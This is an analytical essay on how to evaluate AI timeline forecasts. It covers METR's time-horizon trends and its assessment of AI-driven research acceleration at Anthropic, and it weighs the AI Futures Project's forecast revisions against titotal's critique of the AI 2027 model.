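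- How often did it fail? Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. That summary doesn't show whether it won narrowly on every problem or won easily on some and lost on others. A company that wanted to leave it unsupervised would need the result of each run, including how bad the worst one was.

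## Checking an extrapolation from current trends to a date

Even a well-run test describes only the models tested. To predict a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how fast AI is improving and specify how good it needs to become. Many short-term predictions take their rate of improvement from METR's graph of time horizons.

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fitted a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%.

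Suppose a model completes 90% of the tasks that take a person one hour, 50% of those that take ten hours, and 10% of those that take 100 hours. Its 50% horizon is ten hours. On the same curve, its 80% horizon is about 2.3 hours. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model runs.

METR's original estimate was that horizons doubled about every seven months. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that they now double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours. If growth continues at a steady rate, this formula gives the wait for any longer horizon:

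months to target = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(target ÷ current level)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. It takes about 2.6 doublings to get from 27 hours to 167, a month of full-time work, and about 6.2 to get from 27 hours to 2,000, a work-year. The dates below are measured from METR's update on November 20, 2026.

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every seven months |
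|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 22 months (October 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |

### What moves the date

Requiring a higher success rate delays every date in the table. METR estimated that several leading models released between November 2025 and February 2026 had 50% horizons six to ten times as long as their 80% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were almost 12 hours and 1 hour 10 minutes. If the same ratio applies now, an employer who needs 80% reliability has to wait 9 to 12 months longer at the fast doubling time, or 18 to 23 months longer at the slow one.

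The starting level matters less than the doubling time. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact, even if only a few people tried. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test and that could change the doubling time itself.

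The growth rate is the biggest source of uncertainty because an error in it affects every doubling. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of companies' computing, because that share can't keep growing forever. METR's figures don't yet show a slowdown, since doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year. If growth slowed after one more year to a doubling every seven months, horizons would reach a work-year in July 2029 instead of October 2028.

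Growth could also keep speeding up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, horizons would reach a work-year in about 17 months. They would become infinite after 36 months, because infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. Assuming a curve like this means assuming that AI will soon be able to do tasks of any length, so the assumption needs its own evidence.

Epoch AI compared several curves by how well each predicted results that weren't used to fit it. Three of four measures of AI ability, including METR's horizon, had accelerated since 2023. Two straight trends, the second steeper than the first, described the data best, which suggests a single change of pace rather than continuous acceleration. Epoch AI dates that change to 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

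A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

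### Whether any horizon amounts to human-level work

Extrapolating a trend in time horizons gives a date for AGI only if some horizon counts as AGI. The AI Futures Project has tried to choose a horizon for an easier target, the automated coder, which is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings his date for the automated coder forward by more than six months.

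By August, Lifland and colleagues thought it unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. Over a year at a company, an engineer's instructions change several times, and she abandons work that turns out to be pointless and remembers why. That differs from doing one 2,000-hour task with a checkable answer. A model could do very long tasks that someone else has specified and still be poor at the engineer's kind of work.

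Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share METR's graph as evidence that AI will soon replace a large part of the office workforce, when it measures software tasks. METR added more open-ended tasks in November, and models did worse on those that needed judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

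In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark horizons with data OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their companies. For September 1, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts.

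Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. He calculated the 26.7 hours from models' scores on a different index, and METR's similar figure in November was for 50% success. METR's 80% horizon for the Mythos preview in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 15 times OpenAI's figure. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to complete, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter were impossible, even a perfect AI could not reach 80% success.

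A 15-fold gap is still large. If it stayed constant, horizons in real work would lag behind METR's by about 14 months at the current doubling time. If it is growing, as Naam argues, METR's doubling time does not apply to real work. An evaluator should therefore ask for growth figures from the kind of work the prediction is about, even if those figures cover a shorter period.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

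Several forecasters changed their dates in November 2026, mainly in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) more than to time horizons. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay METR.

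METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025 covers only well-specified tasks. The main public evidence for the estimate is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating how hard each test is and how able each model is. AECI adds hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

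Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's estimates of the speed-up.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| AECI, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
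| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. We can't check its guess that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

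### Whether AI caused the acceleration

The size of the speed-up depends partly on where the analyst places the bend in the trend. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page, reports calculations Anthropic made when it released the Mythos preview. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the new trend started with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.3 if it started with the next model, Opus 4.6. The second figure relies on very few models, so a single unusually good one could produce it.

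Mythos may have been such a model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a one-time jump and the underlying pace staying the same. He argues that METR's data on unreleased models rule this out. Including those data raised Anthropic's estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The two explanations could both be partly right. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Mythos fits the data quite well if progress also became 1.63 times as fast. If this is right, part of METR's doubling comes from a jump that Anthropic might not repeat.

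The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist raised a deeper objection after METR's report, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. If AI had sped up research on top of the gains from reasoning models, we might expect two doublings at each company, but each has had only one. So Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI did, about a year later.

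This would explain the timing, and it fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers. It doesn't explain why METR, after seeing internal data, thought AI was causing most of the *current* acceleration. METR's reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how well they answer nostalgebraist's argument.

The two explanations lead to very different forecasts for 2027. If Anthropic has caught up by adopting a method that others already use, its progress should continue at the new rate and eventually slow as the easy gains from that method run out. If AI is doing more and more of the research, progress should keep getting faster.

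### From a doubled pace to an SAR in 2027

Lifland and colleagues accept METR's central estimates and infer that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. One way to get this number is to count 80% of a twofold speed-up on a multiplicative scale, since 2<sup>0.8</sup> is about 1.7. With METR's all-developer figure, the same calculation gives only 1.3.

The difference matters because a speed-up of 1.7 had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, while 1.3 would have been at the top of the range that another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected for the year.

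The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
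| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that AI research can accelerate itself without more computing power | During 2027 |
| Keep only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The last method uses the group's full model, which simulates many possible futures. The group discarded the futures that didn't match the estimated speed-up. When it also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because a speed-up of that size implies slower growth than most of the remaining futures had.

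The group used these results and other evidence to predict an SAR in 2027. Its 35–65% range for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 also assumes that an SAR would quickly improve AI in other fields.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. If AECI overstates Anthropic's progress, that one error makes several of the dates too early. In August, three methods had also given similar dates for an automated coder. The group called this a "somewhat encouraging sign" that its forecasts were robust, then changed them substantially within three months.

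Discarding every simulated future that doesn't match a speed-up of 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as exact. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7, and a report like METR's would be five times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it isn't. She should then raise her 4% to 17%, and the report would have to be 24 times as likely to justify 50%. She might reasonably decide that her 4% was foolish, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz thinks many people who were shocked by METR's report should have believed the companies months before. But if the 4% was foolish, the model that produced it was badly wrong, and its simulated futures are a poor basis for a new date.

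Lifland and colleagues recognise this problem. They list possible reasons for the model's error but reach no firm conclusion about which is right.

Davidson wrote the 2021 report on starting probabilities, and his model appears in the table. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he agrees that the new evidence points strongly towards earlier automation of AI research. He is less sure that superintelligence would follow quickly, because testing ideas takes computing power, and an AI that has ideas a hundred times as fast as human researchers may still have to wait for its experiments.

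Davidson rejects the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power, because Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while its training compute grew no faster than before. But the same evidence would also fit a limit on progress at several times today's pace. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, which would need more computers even with extra research labour. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Someone persuaded by Davidson's caution could accept an SAR in 2027 and still put the probability of TED-AI by the end of that year at much less than 50%.

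### How often the forecasters have changed their minds

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. By November 2025, after slower progress than the scenario described, he was saying "around 2030". In 2026, all of his group's main revisions moved its forecasts earlier.

| Date of forecast | Target | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
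| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | During 2027 | During 2027 |

The last row is the most striking because an SAR is harder to build than an automated coder. In August, Lifland gave even odds that AI would automate coding by January 2030, but in November he thought AI would probably automate all of AI research by the end of 2027.

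It is reasonable to change a forecast, since a forecaster who kept the same date through two years of new measurements would be ignoring them. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain what led to each change in April. Their forecasts have also moved in both directions, which suggests that they aren't simply looking for reasons to expect AGI sooner.

Still, three revisions in the same direction in one year are a reason to suspect that the forecasters were reacting too slowly. If a forecaster can expect her next revision to make her date earlier, she should make it earlier now. But the November revision may instead have been an overreaction to one dramatic report, and we can't yet tell which is true.

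The revisions also show that a median alone is a poor summary of a forecast. Lifland's August forecast for an automated coder had a median of January 2030, but it gave a 10% chance by June 2027 and reached 90% only by October 2070. Quoting only the median would have left out that 43-year range. The lower end of the range was more informative, because it showed that he already considered 2027 possible.

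### What self-reported productivity gains are worth

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work, yet forecasters often ask researchers how much it speeds up research. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source programmers to do a set of tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

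In a later study with newer tools (METR, 2026), programmers from the first study took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. These results probably understate the benefit, because people who found AI very useful were less willing to take part and do tasks without it. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up these programmers by late 2025, but it couldn't say by how much.

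Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains, averaging a fourfold speed-up in an internal survey in April 2026. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that, taken literally, this would mean the AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having its technical employees fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. He considered that very unlikely. A programmer who used to spend half her time coding, and now codes four times as fast, gets her whole job done only 1.6 times as fast.

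METR (2026) had already criticised the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for having too few respondents and overly coarse questions, whose framing could affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

The choice between these sources can move a forecast by years. In August, Lifland and colleagues described a simple model in which the *gain* from AI (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, until coding is 20 times as fast as without AI. The formula for time horizons also applies to this gain. The table uses Kokotajlo's doubling time and target and varies only the current speed-up.

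| Current speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | METR's newly recruited programmers | April 2030 |
| 1.7 times | Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research work | August 2028 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |

The date in the first row is probably too late, because the programmers METR studied used older tools and the sample left out some of the people who benefited most. But the date in the last row relies on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, and such estimates have already been wrong about whether it helped at all.

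Lifland and colleagues argue that even exaggerated answers can show how fast the gain is growing if people always exaggerate by the same factor. In seven months, the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff went from 1.25 to 4, so the reported gain (the speed-up minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But suppose the first answers were accurate and enthusiasm led staff to report triple the real gain by the end. The real gain would then have risen from 0.25 to 1, doubling every three and a half months. To find out whether the exaggeration is growing, Anthropic would need to time some of the respondents working with and without AI at each survey.

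Outsiders have also tried to estimate the gain from the company's output. METR researcher Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs or code that people wouldn't have bothered to write. Some of his colleagues disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

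In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's report. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Because researchers also need compute for their experiments, Cotra assumes that this takes nine times as much effective labour, the square of three. She raises her rough estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner at this pace. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff now informally report.

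The tenfold figure is too uncertain for this match to be good evidence, because squaring magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, algorithms need to improve 1.6 times as fast, which requires about 2.6 times as much effective research labour. The staff's twelvefold speed-up would then be a large exaggeration. Cotra works at METR but didn't contribute to the report or see the unredacted version, so we can't infer what the hidden evidence contains from her calculation.

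### Weighing evidence that outsiders cannot inspect

METR's conclusion deserves more weight than a company's description of itself. METR's staff saw the internal data, could say what they thought, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence behind their findings. They also had less reason than Anthropic to impress investors.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version of this assessment gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

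The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers a much clearer "no" than the private document did. The number also mattered to Anthropic because, as Cotra explains, a doubling of progress due to AI would cross a threshold in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed their early warning threshold.

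METR isn't a substitute for a second team that can check the same data. It worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models itself. Its central estimate was a judgement shared by most of the staff involved, which suggests that some didn't share it. Anthropic also decided what the public could see. Its commercial reason for the redactions is believable, but the hidden evidence could still make the public case look stronger or weaker to another expert. Mowshowitz assumes the private case is stronger, and he may be right, but METR's remark about several plausible interpretations is a reason to be less sure.

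An evaluator can treat the report as testimony from someone well placed to know. Suppose that before reading it, she gave a 25% chance that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by at least half. She thinks METR would reach a conclusion like this 80% of the time if that were true and 20% of the time if it weren't. In the second case, a better training method might have caused the acceleration instead. The report should multiply her odds by four, which raises her probability to 57%. If she could check the redacted data herself, she might move much closer to 0% or 100%.

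She should adjust her probability of an SAR by the end of 2027 less, because a large speed-up now doesn't guarantee that AI will soon replace researchers completely. She should adjust her probability of AGI even less, since AGI requires abilities that AI research doesn't.

Future scores can partly test the explanations for the faster trend without revealing Anthropic's methods. On METR's graph, the recent trend in AECI is about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before October 2025. If Anthropic gained a lasting but one-time boost, as nostalgebraist suggests, its models should gain roughly another 29 points by November 2027. They should gain noticeably more if AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, and less if Mythos was mainly a lucky jump. Anthropic would have to let METR publish the new scores, but it has already allowed a graph that shows unreleased models without their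 names.

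## Criticising a prediction without dismissing it

An evaluator who checks a detailed forecast closely will almost always find mistakes and must then decide which ones matter. A doubtful assumption about growth can move the predicted date by decades, while a mislabelled graph may not affect it at all.

### What a good critique contains

A critic should begin by stating the claim in words its author would accept. Around January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast of superhuman AI. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that they compared the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with newer median dates, and that some presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo had indeed moved his median for AGI from 2028 to the end of 2030, but some of the articles also wrongly implied that he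 had once been confident of 2027.

A critic should name the premise she rejects. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) does this for the AI Futures Project's November forecast. The forecast treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as one more milestone of AI research. Many people who forecast later dates expect that step to be slow, because AI would need data from fields outside AI research. METR's report on Anthropic contains no evidence about that step, so it shouldn't change their minds.

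The forecast for TED-AI depends heavily on this premise. Suppose two readers both give SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. One thinks that if SAR arrives by then, TED-AI has a 70% chance of following before the year ends, which gives TED-AI a 42% chance overall. The other puts that 70% at 10%, which gives TED-AI a 6% chance. Their forecasts differ by a factor of seven even if they agree about everything in METR's report.

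The critic's own probability matters too. Tadepalli says only that he doesn't think superintelligence in 2027 is likely, which could mean 5% or 40%. He also sums up the forecast as "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027", although its range for TED-AI, 35–65%, starts well below 50%. If his own figure is 40%, he and some of the forecasters hardly disagree.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives readers more to check, because it offers its own forecast to grade alongside Anthropic's. It asks what probability Anthropic had in mind, since wording such as "we expect" suggests more than 50%. It expects Anthropic's prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. Instead, it forecasts that by early 2027 AI will perhaps double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies, and will usually succeed at tasks that take one of their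 engineers a full day. METR's figure of 27 hours for public models suggests that this forecast may have been too cautious, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

Finally, the critic should say what would change her mind, and admit it when something does. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes as a key error the earlier expectation that time horizons on easily checked software tasks would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. They turned out to be about 20 times as long, and the same piece revises its forecast towards faster progress.

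### What dismissals get right

The most common way to dismiss a prediction is to point out that the person making it will profit if others believe it. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that company leaders have selfish reasons for backing calls to slow AI down, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. This suspicion is a reason to give the leaders' words less weight, and we can estimate how much less.

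Suppose an evaluator gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by some date, and a chief executive then announces that it will. If he had nothing to gain, she might think he was 90% likely to announce this if AGI was coming by that date and 10% likely if it wasn't. Hearing the announcement would then raise her probability to 50%. If he is trying to attract investors, she might think he is 60% likely to make the announcement even if AGI isn't coming, so hearing it should raise her probability only to about 14%. His financial interest makes the announcement much weaker evidence for AGI, but it gives her no reason to lower her estimate below 10%.

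Another kind of dismissal treats AI as hype from the start. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term was marketing even in the 1955 proposal that introduced it, and that it still covers unrelated technologies, such as programs that predict protein shapes, play chess or write text. This is a good reason to reject the inference that because "AI" has mastered chess, "AI" will soon master law. The argument doesn't affect a forecast that lists the tasks and the kind of system, since that forecast would mean the same without the word "AI".

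Past failed predictions justify a low starting probability, but they don't show that a particular forecaster keeps repeating one mistake. For example, the criticism that Kokotajlo always puts AGI five years away would not fit his early forecasts. In 2018 he told the forecasting site Metaculus that he gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, which he and Lifland now read as a median of roughly 2070. His median fell to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 by the end of 2022. The criticism fits the period since then better, because his median was about five years away in December 2022 and again in January 2026, although it was much closer in between.

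Claims about what AI can never do are the hardest to defend, because they cover every future system, including those built with methods not yet invented. Claims about present systems are much safer. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI can't yet do any 2022 job from start to finish, not even a translator's. That claim is specific enough to check, though anyone who repeats it next year will have to check it again. Thompson also greatly admires one of the best-known arguments for slow change, but after praising it, he asks what would happen if it were wrong.

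### The same faults among believers

People who expect AGI soon also attack motives. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay that Thompson admires, begins by suggesting that the essay is popular "primarily because people would like it to be true, myself included". That may explain the essay's popularity, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

Others appeal to credentials. When a physicist criticised the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, one commenter objected that people who have worked in top AI laboratories are best placed to choose a model's assumptions. That experience may well help someone guess how fast AI research will speed up, but a critic doesn't need it to notice that a program doesn't use one of its inputs.

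Another reader of the same critique thought it made no real difference to policy whether AI could do its own research by 2026 or by 2033. Governments may need to prepare in either case, but a believer who makes this argument is no longer defending the date, and shouldn't keep using 2027 as the reason for urgency.

Believers can also make too much of early successes. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found the scenario's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated", with progress about a month behind, but noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. A few months later, the AI 2027 team itself estimated that progress on its numerical predictions was only about 65% of the expected pace.

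### How the AI 2027 model produced its dates

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) wrote what is probably the most thorough public critique of a short timeline, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. It examines only the part of *AI 2027* that forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. He describes this as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

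The simpler of the model's two methods starts from METR's time horizon at 80% success, which it sets at 15 minutes. Each forecaster chooses the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic, who built the model with him, chose six weeks. The model then projects the horizon forward until it reaches that length and adds some months for the AI to become cheap.

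The growth curve can take several forms. In one, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. In another, which the forecasters called superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They gave each of these a probability of 40–50% and assigned the rest to slowing growth. For either curve, they also assumed that better AI speeds up AI research, which shortens the wait further. They ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers and reported how often each date came up.

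The forecasters preferred a method called "benchmarks and gaps", which starts from a later point. They first estimated when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. They then used time horizons for the next part of the forecast, and finally added estimates of how long AI would need for the remaining skills, such as working on very large programs.

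### titotal's objections

He mainly criticises the superexponential curve. On such a curve, the horizon becomes infinite after a fixed time, here 45 months, *wherever it starts*. The table uses his equation to show how long the horizon takes to reach Lifland's ten years, before accounting for any speed-up from AI research.

| Horizon at the start | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
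|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would be useless, yet starting the superexponential curve from that level delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by only eight months. Under steady doubling, the delay would be more than 13 years. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with the nanosecond figure, the most likely date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The model's early dates therefore depended much more on the chosen curve than on the measured abilities of AI.

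This doesn't prove the curve is wrong. As titotal acknowledged, a formula can be a good approximation for a few years and absurd outside them. But the forecasters needed a reason to choose this curve, and he found their reasons weak. One, for example, was that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. He pointed out that this makes progress look faster than it is, because newer models appear on the graph with less delay than older ones did.

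Their best argument was that longer tasks may need few additional skills. Someone who can manage a year-long project can probably manage a two-year one, while going from one day to two may require learning to plan. A commenter added that an AI better than people at everything should match them on tasks of any length, given the same amount of time. In reply, titotal asked what would drive the improvement. At the model's central values, the horizon would at some point go from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, with hardly any time to add computers, data or staff. The commenter's argument is a good reason to expect very long horizons eventually, but it isn't evidence of when the acceleration begins or how sharp it is.

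The objections about fit concern how well the model matches the past. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research was going 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect of AI tools was 3–30%. One reader suggested a simple repair in which progress by people is separated from progress by AI, and only progress by AI grows exponentially.

He also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fit closely, but by 2030 one had risen to infinity while the other had reached a task length of only a few months. With so few points, a close fit to past data can't show which forecast is right. He then drew six defensible curves, which put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from mid-2026 to never.

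For the preferred method, the write-up described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the program instead used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. titotal first called the write-up a falsehood, then withdrew the word and apologised after finding those dates in one of its tables. He still thought readers would get the wrong impression.

### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal and paid him $500 under a scheme that rewards people who find errors. In their reply, they agreed to drop the argument about release dates and to make clear that even their "exponential" case accelerates once AI speeds up research. They also agreed that a graph they had shared widely didn't represent the model. Lifland had drawn it with a simpler formula, in which each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, and had run out of time to replace it.

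The error in the graph was embarrassing and a reason to trust the forecasters' presentation less, but it didn't make 2027 less likely. Kokotajlo had cited a new AI model that landed on the curve as weak evidence for the forecast. Lifland said that on a correct graph the new models would have been slightly above the curve, which if anything favours earlier dates.

They rejected his central conclusion. Lifland thought that modelling an important factor by judgement was better than leaving it out for lack of data. By then he had released an updated model with medians of 2029 and 2030, which still gave superhuman coders a 25–40% chance by the end of 2027. Someone who was sure that growth wouldn't accelerate by itself, but accepted everything else, would still get more than 10%. This last figure is the most useful in the exchange, because it shows that rejecting the disputed premise makes 2027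 much less likely without ruling it out.

The pair also called their forecast the best available and challenged others to do better. A critic doesn't have to accept that challenge, because the best available forecast may still be too poor to use. A commenter complained that the mathematics gave authority to what were really well-informed people's intuitions. Lifland partly agreed. He had hesitated to add a disclaimer because it might lead some readers to think the model useless, and he conceded that his hesitation might be motivated reasoning.

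At first, Lifland and Kokotajlo said the critique wouldn't move their overall median much. Lifland later edited the reply to say it might. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, which he attributes to corrections to the model and to METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down.

Other readers disagreed about how much the flaws mattered. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts most of the critique but argues that an imperfect model can still help people make decisions. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data, and wished titotal had left the word "bad" out of the critique's title. The title probably made some readers defensive, but it has no bearing on whether the curve was justified.

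### What later measurements settled

METR has since published results that can be used to test some of the growth assumptions. In May 2026, about 13 months after *AI 2027* appeared, METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The table shows the horizon each assumption implies for that month, starting from 15 minutes in April 2025.

| Growth assumption | 80% horizon in May 2026 |
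|---|---|
| METR's original trend, doubling every seven months | 54 minutes |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| Each doubling 10% shorter, without research speed-ups | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Each doubling 10% shorter, with speed-ups and Jurkovic's central values | Close to 250 hours by mid-2026 |
| *Measured* | *3 hours 6 minutes* |

The original trend was the most cautious choice and the closest to the historical data, but it was too slow by a factor of more than three. The full superexponential curve was too fast by a factor of about 80. The two assumptions in between give predictions only half an hour apart, far less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements, so the result can't settle the main point in dispute, which was whether growth speeds up by itself. Epoch AI's later finding, that a single change of pace fits the data best, slightly favours titotal.

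Later results have also tested the choice of ceiling for RE-Bench. A curve fitted freely to the early scores would have levelled off at about 0.5. The forecasters assumed a ceiling of 2 because people had already scored 1, and titotal objected that they had almost no evidence for that number. By the end of 2025 the best score was 1.13, so the forecasters were right to reject the free fit, although we still can't tell whether 2 is correct.

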